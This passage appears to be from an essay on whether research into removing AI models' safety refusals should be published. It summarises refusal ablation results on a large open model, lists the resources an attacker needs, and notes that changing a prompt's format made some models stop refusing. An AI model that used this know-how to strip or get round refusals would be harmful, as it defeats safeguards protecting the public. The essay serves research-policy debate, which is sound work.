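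In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) applied refusal ablation to the 320-billion-parameter model GLM-5.3-Flash and lowered its refusal rate by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven tests. They give the most detailed account of what an attacker needs, which is the weights, eight high-end GPUs, a few hundred harmful prompts and about five minutes to write the altered files. They argue that the attack is not new because the method, the original model and the altered model were all public before the paper. They also acknowledge, citing Kapoor and colleagues, that people dispute how open releases affect marginal risk.

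Two things weaken their argument. The altered model appears on Hugging Face under the name of their own research organisation, so part of the baseline is that organisation's earlier release. Their results also show that the usual public version of the method removed less than a tenth as much refusal from this model as their corrected version did, so describing the correction gives attackers something that the 2024 paper did not. Shi and colleagues concede that their engineering details reduce an attacker's uncertainty, but say that defenders need the same details to check models.

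They did withhold their code, because it would work on many models of the same kind, whereas the altered model is only one. Withholding the code rather than the model seems right, since the code would also work on models that developers have yet to release. Arditi and colleagues published their demonstration in 2024, when both the models and the demand looked less worrying.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* gives the frankest statement of the risk it adds, calling it "real but narrower than it first appears". It says the work would help people who already have a model's weights and want to distribute a version without refusals, by giving them a faster way to find where to intervene. The gain is concentrated in newer model designs, because good tools for removing refusals from transformers already exist. This is far more informative than a general claim that the technique is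 public, though the statement does not estimate how many people want to remove refusals from the newer designs.

Other authors acknowledge the danger without arguing that such misuse was already possible. Joad and colleagues write that people could misuse techniques like theirs to suppress refusals, describe their work as analysis rather than deployment, and release their code. They don't discuss whether the code makes misuse easier or whether anyone wants it. *WRDO* (2026) calls its method inherently dual-use and suggests that it may also help to restore refusals in models that have lost them. That could help a company that unknowingly received an altered model, but people who downloaded one on purpose have no reason to repair it.

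Conference rules can prompt statements about risk without setting a standard of evidence for them. In 2024 the NeurIPS checklist asked authors to discuss the possible negative effects of their work, and to describe safeguards if they released data or models with a high risk of misuse. The first request applies well to a method for altering other people's models, but the second fits poorly because the authors may release no model. A more relevant question for the refusal paper would have been who could use its method but not the existing ones.

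### Openness and restraint

Part of the case for openness is that claims about safeguards often fail when other people check them. Outside researchers broke the best-known tamper-resistant training method within months, and *INSEP* found weaknesses in several defences against refusal ablation. Such tests need enough published detail for outsiders to repeat the work. Shi and colleagues withheld their code and list this as a limitation, because anyone verifying the results has to rebuild the software from a written description.

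Reports that a defence fails are dual-use, because attackers can learn from them which models are easy targets. But attackers can also discover the failure by trying, and a developer that trusts a broken defence may release a model it would otherwise have kept closed. Early publication therefore seems clearly better for this kind of finding.

Openness also lets people outside the large companies contribute. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) describes a way to check whether a model's internal activity matches its refusal of a dangerous biology question. DeLeeuw, an independent researcher, built it over one weekend, mostly on consumer hardware, and it extends the single-direction finding. In his tests, modest changes to a prompt's format or the permitted length of a reply made some models stop refusing. The results are preliminary, but a system that shared refusal research only with vetted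 institutions might well have excluded him.

His project shows that partial restrictions are also workable. He used a model with its refusals removed to write some test prompts that an ordinary model might have refused to write. He put the most hazardous prompts behind an access check and published the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe also note, though their framework leaves this out, that when AI companies publish research, outsiders can see what they are working on and hold them to account.

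Neel Nanda thinks the 2024 paper's effect on research outweighs its other effects. In his later comment on the refusal post, he calls the paper one of the most influential he has supervised, with more than 400 citations. He says it inspired at least some research at every leading AI company, and that for a time people often named it when he asked what had brought them into interpretability. He believes it interested people because it was a compelling application that would have been hard to fake.

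Nanda supervised the work, so he is not a neutral judge of its value, and the citation count includes papers that attack models as well as papers that protect them. But his explanation matters to the choice between partial and full publication. If the jailbreak persuaded people because it visibly worked, a paper without the attack would have drawn fewer researchers into the field. Leaving out only the runnable demonstration would have lost fewer of them, since the paper could still have reported the results.

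Whatever benefits publication turns out to have, withholding a method keeps the choice open, because researchers can publish it later but can't withdraw it once people have copied it. This matters more when the method will also work on future models. In 2024, a few months' delay would have kept people from using an easier method on weak models. If an equally convenient method were discovered in December 2026, the same delay would keep people from using it on models that can turn public software fixes into working attacks.

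The harm from withholding findings can also grow. If a company's researchers find such a shortcut and don't publish it, other developers may release open models without knowing about the weakness, and outsiders can't test any defence the company builds. A short delay, with notice to developers who are about to release weights, would avoid most of these problems. The delay would need a set publication date, because no event comparable to completing a move to new cryptography would tell researchers when to publish.
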